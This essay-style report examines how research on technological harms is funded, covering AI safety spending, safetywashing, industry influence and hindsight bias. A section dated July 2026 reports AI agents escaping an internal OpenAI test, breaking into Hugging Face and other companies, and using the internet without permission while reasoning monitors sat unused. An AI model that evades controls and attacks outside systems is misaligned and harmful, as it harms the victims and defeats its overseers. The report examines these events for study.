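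The mid-2026 tally of charitable funders shows about $550 million given to AI safety in 2025, though the total involves some guesswork and double counting. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts corporate investment in AI that year at $581.7 billion, including mergers, minority stakes, share offerings and private funding. For every $1,000 of that investment, charities gave about 95 cents to safety. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the investment figure includes purchases of existing companies, which are not research, and the safety figure omits AI companies' own spending. Still, the charitable total equals only 0.16% of private investment alone, which was $344.7 billion.

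### Safetywashing

Some of the growth may be product development labelled as safety research. Critics use "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary improvements in a system's abilities as progress on safety. Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues tested for this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined dozens of language models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model, then checked how closely each safety benchmark followed that score. Several followed it very closely, including a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A company can improve on such a benchmark just by training a larger model. Other benchmarks, including some for bias, had little connection with capability, and more capable models did worse on safety in a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

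The history of the field's most successful method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, supports the critics. People compare pairs of answers, a program learns to predict which they prefer, and developers then train the model to give answers that the program scores highly. Researchers interested in safety developed the method to teach models goals that are hard to write down, and it later made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. The number of preprints on it and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and most of the researchers writing them no longer think of it as a safety topic.

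The conference count gives a rough measure of how much safety research has commercial value. Training models to behave as intended, making them robust, attacking them to find weaknesses and building safeguards account for 1,240 of the 2,328 safety papers, or 53%. A company selling a chatbot would want most of that work even if it had no interest in preventing catastrophe, because customers dislike a product that insults them or is easily tricked into giving dangerous instructions. Research on monitoring, deception by models, groups of interacting agents and "control", which means keeping a system safe even if it is trying to cause harm, has less immediate commercial value. Those four subfields account for 141 papers, or 6%.

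Defenders of such work answer that a safety method protects people only if it is used, and companies adopt methods that also improve their products. They add that a safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate with capability, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect. Both points are right, but work can be valuable without needing special funding. If a larger model would bring the improvement anyway, a donor's money does more good elsewhere. Papers that companies had commercial reasons to want are also poor evidence that anyone was acting on an early warning.

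Research on AI risk did not wait for a disaster. All 999 of the 2026 papers were accepted before July 2026, and since 2015 donors had been paying for work with no obvious commercial use. The case differed from leaded petrol in two ways. Some of the money came from people who cared about unlikely but enormous harms and needed nobody's approval to spend it. Researchers could also watch the technology become more capable every few months, which partly replaced damage as a reason to study the risks. But AI is only a partial exception to the pattern of neglect. In 2022, when experiments had been possible for at least six years, safety papers were still 1% of the total.

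### The break-in of July 2026

AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction. In July 2026, a group of them escaped from an internal test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained a limited amount of private data. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, called it the kind of "warning shot" that safety advocates had long worried about, and OpenAI adopted the phrase.

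Other companies then found or admitted similar cases. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) records that Anthropic discovered three break-ins by its own models after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Google confirmed in September, only after a newspaper asked, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. As with the ozone readings from Halley, some of the evidence existed before anyone examined it.

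More research would not necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for dangerous plans, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. One of its teams had also noticed agents communicating and using the internet without permission in late May. If this account is right, the company failed to act on knowledge it had. However, OpenAI is judging its own tools with hindsight. Outsiders had little basis for judging how far to trust such tools, because only 53 papers on monitoring had appeared at the three conferences in more than seven years.

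OpenAI responded quickly, moving staff to security and safety work and putting much more computing power into monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned runs. In late September, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and delayed the release of a new one.

An effect on funding for independent research is much harder to find. That August, the AI company Thinking Machines offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits, which *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) presents as a companion to the company's newly released models. In October the chip maker Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to British safety researchers, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*. Nine days later Britain assigned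 £415 million to four security programmes. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* lists £130 million of that for two cyber defence projects, which protect computers from attack but do not explain why an AI system would attack them. The break-in may have contributed to any of these decisions, but the only evidence is the timing.

The largest increase was under way beforehand. The tally of charitable funders put expected funding for 2026 at about $1.8 billion, more than three times the 2025 figure. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, had moved about $177 million by June, nearly three times its total for 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments that one research non-profit had received in 2025. This money came from the rising value of AI companies, not from fear of their products. Five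 months is a short time for a new grant programme, so an effect could still appear.

Earlier philanthropy paid for part of the response. OpenAI brought in the non-profit Redwood Research to help analyse what its agents had done, and Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. Berger says such groups would not exist without donors. He said in September that AI wealth could add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went ahead with their planned share listings. But Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out the uncomfortable result that the people who investigate AI companies would have more money when those companies do well. Unlike Ethyl, the donors cannot veto what researchers publish, but a fall in share prices could shrink the funds for investigating a company just when it is cutting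 corners to survive.

### Present harms or extreme ones

The conference count leaves out research on discrimination, which is classed as ethics and fairness. Many researchers think this is the work society neglects. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. *Time* reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour reading descriptions of abuse and violence so that OpenAI could filter out such text. That spring, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI development. Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that talk of hypothetical future minds distracts from the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data and the concentration of power in a few companies.

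Others object mainly to the quality of the evidence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that nobody can put a useful probability on extinction from AI, because there is no record of similar events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and favor measures that help society withstand many kinds of failure.

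People who fund work on extreme risks reply that a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a certain but smaller one. If AI had a one in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss would be eight million lives. They add that a society can compensate victims of discrimination and fix the program that caused it, while extinction is irreversible. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the estimated probability. At one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that no evidence favors either estimate over the other.

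Since the events of 2026, it is no longer speculative that AI agents can evade controls and attack outside systems without instructions. Whether such behaviour could lead to a permanent loss of human control remains a matter of judgment. That uncertainty is a better argument against expensive restrictions than against research, which is meant to reduce it, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend funding research on AI's risks. A sceptic can still reasonably object to the amount, because money spent on a scenario that never happens cannot be recovered, and researchers who depend on that money have a reason to keep arguing that the scenario is plausible.

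It is less clear that work on catastrophic AI risks gains at the expense of work on immediate harms, or the reverse. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about AI catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe, but no less about bias or misinformation. This does not settle whether the two kinds of work compete for grants, because foundations have fixed budgets, while public concern can grow. The two also draw on different donors. Humanity AI, a coalition of American foundations, promised $500 million over five years when it launched in 2025. In September 2026 it opened a $10 million call for community projects on education, work and culture (Humanity AI, 2026). Its pledge averages about $100 million a year, a quarter of what Coefficient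 Giving spent on AI safety in 2025, though governments and universities also fund fairness research.

Total budgets are a poor guide to which questions remain unstudied, as the search for work on faked intimate images among hundreds of deepfake papers showed. In both camps, the hardest studies are those that need a company's cooperation. An economist who wants to know how a hiring program treats older applicants needs the employer's records, and a researcher who wants to know why an agent ignored its instructions needs to see how the developer trained it. By Stanford HAI's count, industry alone produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and a university produced one. Developers released 80 of the 95 without the training code, which makes it harder for outsiders to check safety claims.

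## How funding and prestige worked across the cases

Of the seven technologies in the table below, only leaded petrol had visible victims before anyone other than its sellers paid for research on its harms.

| Technology | First specific warning | First independent money | Visible damage | Main funders | What held research back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1925, for seven months | 1924 in factories, 1979 in children | Ethyl, General Motors, DuPont | The long-term funders sold the product |
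| CFCs | 1974 | 1973 | 1985 | US agencies, British Antarctic Survey, CFC makers | Disbelief, little credit for monitoring |
| Insecure computers | 1970 | 1960s | 1988 | US military | Secrecy, military priorities |
| Deepfakes | 2015 (propaganda), 2017 (sexual images) | 2016 | 2017 | DARPA | Benchmarks of celebrity-type faces, data hard to get |
| Human genetics | By 1988 | 1990 | Little documented | NIH's genome institute | Scholars depended on the institute they studied |
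| Nanotechnology | By 2003 | Early 2000s | None documented by 2006 | US agencies | Nobody had authority to fill gaps |
| Advanced AI | 1960 | 2015, on any scale | 2026 | Donors, AI companies, governments | Nothing to test, then ridicule and little money |

Someone therefore usually did pay for research before the damage appeared. It is harder to explain why independent funding was so often brief, small or poorly targeted.

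### Knowledge that nobody can sell

Economists have long argued that companies do too little research of any kind. Richard Nelson wrote in 1959 that nobody can predict which inventions basic research will make possible, so its results do the most good when everybody can use them. A company that pays for the research can therefore expect to profit from only a few of its uses. Nelson added that universities and public laboratories are better places for basic research because they are used to publishing what they find.

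Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons why companies underinvest in research. First, research is risky, and a company cannot insure against failure because the insurance would weaken its efforts to succeed. Second, a company can easily lose control of the knowledge it sells, because a buyer can copy it for almost nothing. Buyers also cannot judge what knowledge is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Third, a discovery costs the same to make however many people use it, so any price high enough to reward the discoverer turns away people who could have used it at no extra cost.

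Arrow's example is a series of tests showing that a certain metal resists heat. To collect the full value of the tests, their owner would have to charge everyone who used the metal for its heat resistance, as well as the next inventor who took the hint and tested similar metals. No workable patent law could make this possible. Arrow concluded that a government, or some other body that need not make a profit, needs to pay for research.

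Companies have less incentive to fund research on harms than ordinary research. Suppose a study costs a company *C* and produces knowledge worth *B* to society, but the company can capture only a share *s* of that value. The study is worth doing for society if *B* > *C*, but the company gains only if *sB* > *C*. If the study also has a probability *p* of finding a harm that would cost the company *L* in lost sales, the company gains only if *sB* − *pL* > *C*.

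A subsidy that lowers *C* can lead a company to do more ordinary research. But if *pL* is larger than *sB*, the company is better off without the harm study even when someone else pays for all of it.

Companies do have some reasons to look for harms. It is cheaper to repair a product before selling a million of them, injured customers may sue, and a clean result is good advertising. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that companies are often the first to notice a problem, because they know the product and deal with its users. Asbestos firms saw lung disease in their own workers early on, and Exxon's scientists made accurate predictions of global warming in the late 1970s. Neither problem had a remedy that would have preserved the companies' profits, and they kept the findings to themselves.

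Technology companies routinely gather this kind of evidence because their products record what users do. In 2025 four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents that they said showed the company hiding research on risks to children. They also alleged that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect some sensitive data. Meta said any deletions were meant to protect minors' privacy. If the employees are right, some research on harms that seems not to have been done is in Meta's files, and some was never done because the company did not want the evidence.

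### What happens when the seller pays

Medicine has the best evidence on how a sponsor affects results, because researchers have run thousands of trials on similar questions and disclosed the funders of most of them. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combines 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by source of funding. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

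Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

Part of this has an innocent explanation, since companies pay for large trials of products that already look promising. But that doesn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often than those of other studies did. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. So the bias must come in some other way, perhaps through the choice of question or of the treatment used for comparison.

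More recent trials show a similar gap. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of 303 trials funded only by industry and in 80% of 106 trials funded jointly by industry and others. Favourable trials may attract more citations, which would raise both percentages.

The evidence on harms, which matters most for technology, is poor. Only four of the papers in the Cochrane review compared how sponsored and independent studies reported harms. Sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results on harms, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so they could have been anywhere from about a third less likely to nearly three times as likely to do so.

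Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's article gives a social media example of how a choice of method can hide a harm. Meta's researchers counted a benefit to users' well-being as significant if chance alone would produce such a result less than 10% of the time. A study of the 2020 American election by Meta and academics found that people who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. Chance alone would produce such a result 1.5% of the time, but that figure rose to 7.6% after a correction for the number of outcomes tested, and the team called the effect not significant. The correction was statistically proper, but the result would still have counted as significant under the rule Meta had used for benefits.

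A company can also influence a field without altering anyone's results, by funding only the researchers whose interests already suit it. Those researchers then publish more, win better posts and train more students, while each of them remains honest. Philosophers of science call this industrial selection.

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for signs of such influence. In 49% of the articles, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 20% of the articles gave readers enough information to discover a tie. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more of these articles almost always had a tie.

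Ties were also unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, which directs attention to users, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work.

The definition of a tie is broad enough to include writing a paper with a Google employee, even if the paper criticizes Facebook. Bak-Coleman and West's team cannot tell whether companies changed what researchers studied, chose people already studying those topics, or approached scientists who had become famous. In each case, the field would look much the same to a student, who would see that the people at the top work with the companies.

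### How reviewers treat unfamiliar ideas

Arrow's argument concerns companies, but universities and public funders neglected harm research too. *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (Nelson, 2006) criticized economists, including Nelson's younger self, for explaining universities merely as a response to market failures. He argued that to understand what academics study, one has to look at how scientific communities work. Much of that depends on what other scientists think of an idea.

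In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied how reviewers scored novel proposals in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on endocrine-related diseases. The team gave each of 142 reviewers 15 proposals chosen at random, which produced 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs, and hid reviewers' and applicants' names from each other. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel proposals scored lower.

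Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own speciality, by up to 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, probably because specialists see more of a proposal's faults. The effect of novelty was of similar size. Lovelock's experience fits this explanation, since the chemist who called his proposal bogus had enough expertise to feel sure that nobody could measure CFCs at parts per trillion.

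The experiment's designers acknowledge that they could assign reviewers at random but could not do the same with novelty, so the most novel proposals may really have been worse on average.

Later studies of grants mostly found the same pattern. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined more than 100,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2015 and measured risk in four ways, including how far a project departed from the investigator's earlier work. On all four measures, the NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, and the difference was largest for new investigators. *Peer review* (2022), an experiment with mock reviews, found that a proposal's risks predicted its score more strongly than its strengths did. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarizes similar findings about the European Research Council and a Swiss funding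 programme.

Journals seem more open to new ideas. Teplitskiy and Peng (2020), in *Does peer review stifle innovation?*, studied about 20,000 submissions to two biology journals. Reviewers neither favoured nor penalized novelty, and editors at the more prestigious journal selected for it. Wadley, in *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty*, reports that the 49 journals in a later study by the same group favoured novel work if it was well situated in the existing literature. The evidence on grants is mixed. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, in *Choose Your Moments*, found that scientists typically prefer to fund projects on which reviewers disagree.

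These findings may differ because editors judge finished results, while grant reviewers have only a proposal to go on. If so, harm research that needs expensive equipment or many years of data is at a disadvantage, because the researcher has to convince grant reviewers before there is a result to publish. This matters less for work like Molina and Rowland's, which needed only permission to spend an existing grant.

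Recognition of novel research also comes late. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) tracked citations to 1,056,936 papers published in 2001. It counted a paper as novel if the paper cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of distant fields. Only 11% of papers were novel. The most novel 1% in each field had 40% higher odds of eventually being among the most cited in their field and year. Yet they were less likely than ordinary papers to be among the most cited during their first three years, and they appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. Moderately novel papers needed at least nine years to gain a clear citation advantage.

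Few junior researchers can wait nine years, because committees usually judge them on citations over two or three years and on the standing of the journals they publish in. The novel papers also tended to win recognition outside the author's own field, but most of the people who decide on posts and promotions work within it. Research on harms often crosses fields. The work on leaded petrol needed engineers, physicians and eventually a geochemist, and the work on CFCs needed people who understood both chemical reactions and the weather.

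None of these studies looked at harm research separately, and much of that research is not novel. Following the same garage workers for twenty years would have been useful because it was repetitive. Harm research can therefore lose prestige because an early warning seems too strange to take seriously, as happened to Lovelock, or because the patient measurement needed to test it seems too dull to publish, as happened to the observers at Halley. Funding reserved for bold ideas will help people like Lovelock but not an ozone station.

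### What machine-learning papers reward

Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues studied what their own field, machine learning, values. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and coded the important sections of each paper for the values it promoted, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report* (2022). *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that performance was the most common value, appearing in 87% of the papers. Efficiency and novelty were also common.

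The team also searched specifically for ethical values that earlier writers had identified. In her thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane reports the "relative absence" of these values. A student who learned to do research from these papers would have seen few examples of researchers considering what a method might do to people.

Researchers who left harm out of a paper were not necessarily indifferent to it, since conference papers are short and a theorem about optimization may not harm anyone in particular. Highly cited papers are also mostly older, and the growing share of safety papers shows that the field has changed since. But novelty was already among the most common values in the influential papers, so a dislike of new ideas cannot explain why they left out harm. Machine learning researchers were rewarded for new ways to improve a score, and until recently hardly any of the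 scores measured harm.

### Why "nothing went wrong" earns little credit

A study that finds no harm is harder to publish than one that finds some, because journals prefer positive results. Readers also have good reason to discount a finding of no harm from a study as small as Kehoe's examination of 30 men. A researcher may spend five years on a careful study and get only one paper from it, about a product that seems safe.

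People who prevent a harm have the more basic difficulty of showing that their work made a difference. Suppose an effective safety team would cut a company's chance of a serious accident over ten years from 10% to 5%, and a useless one would leave it at 10%. Ten years without an accident would then be 95% likely with the effective team and 90% likely with the useless one. If the company first thought its team was equally likely to be effective or useless, those ten years should raise its estimate that the team is effective only from 50% to about 51% (0.95/(0.95 + 0.90)).

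After an accident, the incentives reverse. Researchers have something to analyse, reporters and legislators want explanations, and a researcher who provides one becomes an authority. Frickel and colleagues add that someone who completes undone science before an accident may lose standing, because the finding challenges people who dominate the field. Rowland, for example, was isolated for years.

Some safety researchers avoid the problem by producing failures on purpose. Karger and Schell showed that Multics was insecure by breaking into it, which was a far better demonstration than saying that nobody had broken in yet. This works well when researchers can cause the failure harmlessly in a test, but they cannot expose children to lead to show that it harms them. The approach may also lead a field to favour alarming demonstrations over the slower work of establishing what is safe, though none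 of the studies above measured that.

### How the cases differ

Unlike research on leaded petrol, research on CFCs always had funders outside the industry. CFC makers also paid for research and had the same reasons as Ethyl to avoid bad news, so industry money alone does not explain the failure over leaded petrol.

Rowland and Molina also made a claim that was easier to test, since researchers could check it with balloon samples within about a year. The critics of leaded petrol expected vague ill health in an unknown fraction of people after years of exposure, which no quick experiment could confirm or rule out. A specific prediction helps a warning gain respect because doubters can test it without first accepting the whole argument.

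Computer security had a rich military funder with no product to sell, and the Air Force panel had calculated that better security would save money. But military funders want secrecy, and officials classified Ware's report. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* distinguishes ignorance throughout society from "institutional ignorance", where the information exists but the people making the decision do not have it. Civilian computer buyers in the early 1970s faced institutional ignorance, so they needed less secrecy at least as much as they needed more research.

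The deepfake case shows that funding alone does little to change which research earns prestige. The researchers had a sponsor, data and many publications. Another $20 million without conditions would probably have funded more papers on faked faces, since those were the easiest to write and compare.

AI developers pay for much of the research on the risks of their own products, as Ethyl did, but social media is a closer match because AI and social media companies both hold the data that outside researchers need. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, warn that growing reliance on data and computing power leaves university language researchers dependent on industry. A researcher who needs special access to a model has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer, even if no contract lets the developer approve manuscripts.

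But AI research has protections that research on leaded petrol lacked. Several developers compete, and donors and governments fund researchers who don't work for them. Companies sometimes publish embarrassing findings, as Anthropic did when it disclosed three break-ins by its own models. Industrial selection is therefore a more realistic worry than outright suppression. It would produce plenty of research on making models behave and little on whether a company should have released them. The large share of safety papers with commercial value is consistent with this, but it would also be consistent with researchers finding those topics interesting.

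### Other explanations for neglect

Sometimes people failed to study a harm because they did not believe in it. CFCs are the best example. Lovelock dismissed the danger in good faith, and NASA's team had sensible reasons to doubt its own readings. People with sincere doubts tend to change their minds when they see evidence, as they did here once the balloon samples and the Antarctic measurements came in.

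Disbelief in the risks only partly explains the neglect of AI safety research. Nearly half of the machine-learning researchers who answered the 2016 survey wanted society to prioritize safety research more, yet three years later hardly any papers at the leading conferences dealt with it. Supporting research in a survey takes little effort, but the gap is so wide that many researchers must have thought the work worthwhile and left it to others.

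Before about 2015, no AI system was capable enough for most of the experiments that researchers now run, so a lack of methods is a better explanation for the neglect of research on AI harms in that period. It also excuses part of the delay in research on lead.

Research was sometimes neglected even when it was possible. The European Environment Agency describes clear warnings about asbestos between 1898 and the 1920s, and recommendations to study deaths among workers. Techniques for monitoring workers' health already existed, but nobody used them systematically. When British vets identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986, the government reassured the public that there was no evidence of cows passing it to their calves. Research to check this began only in 1989, and it eventually found that they did. One favoured theory was that BSE came from scrapie, a related sheep disease, but scientists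 didn't begin experiments on whether cattle could catch scrapie until 1996.

Finally, funders may have had better uses for their money. No budget covers every possible harm, and a sensible official will turn down most proposals, including some whose warnings later appear correct. Nanotechnology is the strongest case for this defence, since no disaster appeared as the field matured and safety's share of the budget fell. The defence also works for civilian computer security in the 1970s, when few businesses had machines that a stranger could reach, but not by 2004, when worms were already causing serious damage.

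None of the three explanations adequately explains the neglect of the follow-up study of leaded petrol that the government's own experts had requested. The best explanation is who funded the research and what they stood to lose. The lack of deepfake research is equally hard to excuse, but the rewards of publishing on an established benchmark explain it better than money does.

The number of applicants also helps show what a field lacked. Many researchers applied for the first AI safety grants in 2015 and to the National Science Foundation's security programme in 2004, which suggests that willing researchers lacked money. If a funder offers money but receives few good proposals, the obstacle is more likely to be careers, data or methods, and a larger grant will mostly pay people to continue what they were already doing.

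## Hindsight, false alarms and the value of studying a harm early

Historians quote William Mansfield Clark's 1922 letter warning about leaded petrol because he was right. If lead in exhaust had proved harmless, they would have had little reason to look for it, and the official who declined to spend a year on experiments would seem careful with public money. Perhaps funders do not underfund harm research, and their refusals look foolish only because people remember the warnings that came true.

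### Judging a decision by its outcome

Learning how something turned out makes it seem more predictable than it was, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 article, describes an experiment with 100 students in Jerusalem. They read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Twenty students who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%. Another twenty, who read the same account with a final sentence saying the British had won, gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff falsely told other groups that the Gurkhas had won or that the war had ended in stalemate, and each group rated the result it was given as more likely than the uninformed students did. Across all versions of the experiment, hearing an outcome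 raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Some increase can be reasonable, since the result of a war is evidence about how strong the two sides were. But people don't notice how much their opinion has changed. When Fischhoff told students the result and asked them to answer as if they did not know it, the students overestimated how much they would have known.

Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists a successful replication in 2021 with 890 participants, and failures in 2024 and 2025. The wider evidence is firmer. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a modest average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (Kneer and Skoczen)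 reports ten later experiments with 2,043 people, in which a harmful outcome made people think the harm had been more probable and the person responsible more negligent.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how people judge a decision not to take precautions. They gave 76 Stanford students evidence about a city that could pay $100,000 a year for a bridge operator to prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage. The operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Among students who had to decide in advance, 24% wanted to hire the operator. Others heard that the city had not hired one and that a flood had followed, and 57% of them held the city liable. A judge told some of these students to imagine how events might have turned out differently, but this made no significant difference.

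The experiment does not show which group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people deciding in advance may underestimate the risk of a disaster. Still, anyone who knows what lead did to children will probably find the warnings of the 1920s more convincing than a fair-minded official would have at the time.

Documents from the time are the best protection against hindsight bias. For example, the 1926 committee's request for follow-up research on leaded petrol shows that the committee thought the research worthwhile before anyone knew what it would find. But people have also written sincere and detailed warnings about things that turned out to be harmless, so such documents don't show how often warnings are right.

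### Choosing the "Late lessons" cases

The best-known collection of neglected warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, whose first volume appeared in 2001. Its editors chose 14 well-known hazards, including asbestos and CFCs, that were understood well enough scientifically to judge how governments had responded. All 14 were "false negatives", meaning people had treated them as harmless until evidence of damage emerged.

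It makes sense to learn from failures, as air-crash investigators do, but a collection of failures cannot show how often warnings come true. The editors could have published the same 14 chapters whether experts had issued 28 warnings or 1,400, as long as 14 were right.

The editors knew about this gap and invited industry representatives to submit cases in which governments had taken unnecessary precautions. The representatives pointed to an American book with about 25 examples, but by the editors' account these were too weak for anyone to submit even the best half-dozen. The volume therefore included no false alarms, though the editors mentioned the millennium bug as a possible one.

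Most contributors to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who had helped discover the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on CFCs and related chemicals. For the second volume (2013), the editors chose topics with advice from the agency's scientific committee and an academy of environmental and occupational health specialists, among others. Herbert Needleman wrote that volume's chapter on leaded petrol with David Gee, who had started the project. These contributors know their subjects very well, but they also have an interest in showing that they were right and that others should have listened sooner.

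### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* collected 88 cases that other writers had described as overreactions. Most came from a few books critical of environmental and health regulation. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. They relied first on international scientific panels, then on national ones, and searched journals only where neither had reviewed the question.

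Only four cases met both conditions. The table counts the verdicts in their full list.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
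| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The most damaging of the four was the American swine flu programme of 1976. Twelve soldiers at a New Jersey base fell ill that January with a new strain resembling the 1918 influenza, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme in December because a rare neurological disease was more common among the vaccinated. The epidemic never came. The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme and probably about as much again on the lawsuits that followed.

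Hansen and Tickner argue that more research could not have prevented any of the four false alarms. Their own account of swine flu casts some doubt on this. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers. Four developed minor symptoms, and the researchers concluded that mass vaccination was unnecessary. A study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. Six volunteers were far too few to rule out a disaster, but the results strengthened the case for one adviser's earlier proposal to produce the vaccine and store it until the danger became clearer. Officials never properly discussed that option, partly because they feared that distributing the vaccine would take too long.

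### Do critics of precaution have a point?

Hansen and Tickner count four false alarms among 88 cases and conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". Their count cannot support so broad a claim. The warning about the MMR vaccine and autism was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, since large studies found no link, and it led many British parents to refuse the vaccine. It is not among the four because no government restricted the vaccine. The 32 uncertain cases matter even more, because if all of them proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise to 36.

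The share is also weak evidence about warnings in general, because the 88 cases came from critics' lists, and some of those lists were poor. For example, a 1994 book, published seven years after the Montreal Protocol, treated the destruction of the ozone layer as a false alarm.

Cox's *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) criticized the classification in an earlier version of the review, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Cox objected that the review labelled many uncertain risks as "real" although nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, he said, it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements, and statistical associations as proven causes. Such rules could classify even a non-existent risk as real, which would explain why the review found so few false alarms.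 Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but stand by their conclusion.

Their definition also omits a common kind of overreaction, in which a government spends a fortune to remove a real but tiny risk. Because the risk existed, the case doesn't count as a false alarm. Critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious threats before there is strong proof of harm, worry at least as much about this waste as about false alarms. According to Cambridge Network's summary, they see the principle as a "blunt instrument" for beating new technologies to death.

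Precaution can also lead to deaths. One critic cited by Hansen and Tickner argues that fear of nuclear accidents left the United States heavily dependent on fossil fuels. They reply that rising costs had already stopped most orders for new reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. That is a fair point about the cause of the dependence, but coal-fired power stations were still killing thousands of Americans a year in 2010. Any assessment of a precaution has to count the harm done by whatever people use instead.

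The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes much of the opposition to precaution to vested interests and to scientists who demand too much proof. The lead industry fits that description. But pointing to the motives of some opponents does not refute the argument about costs.

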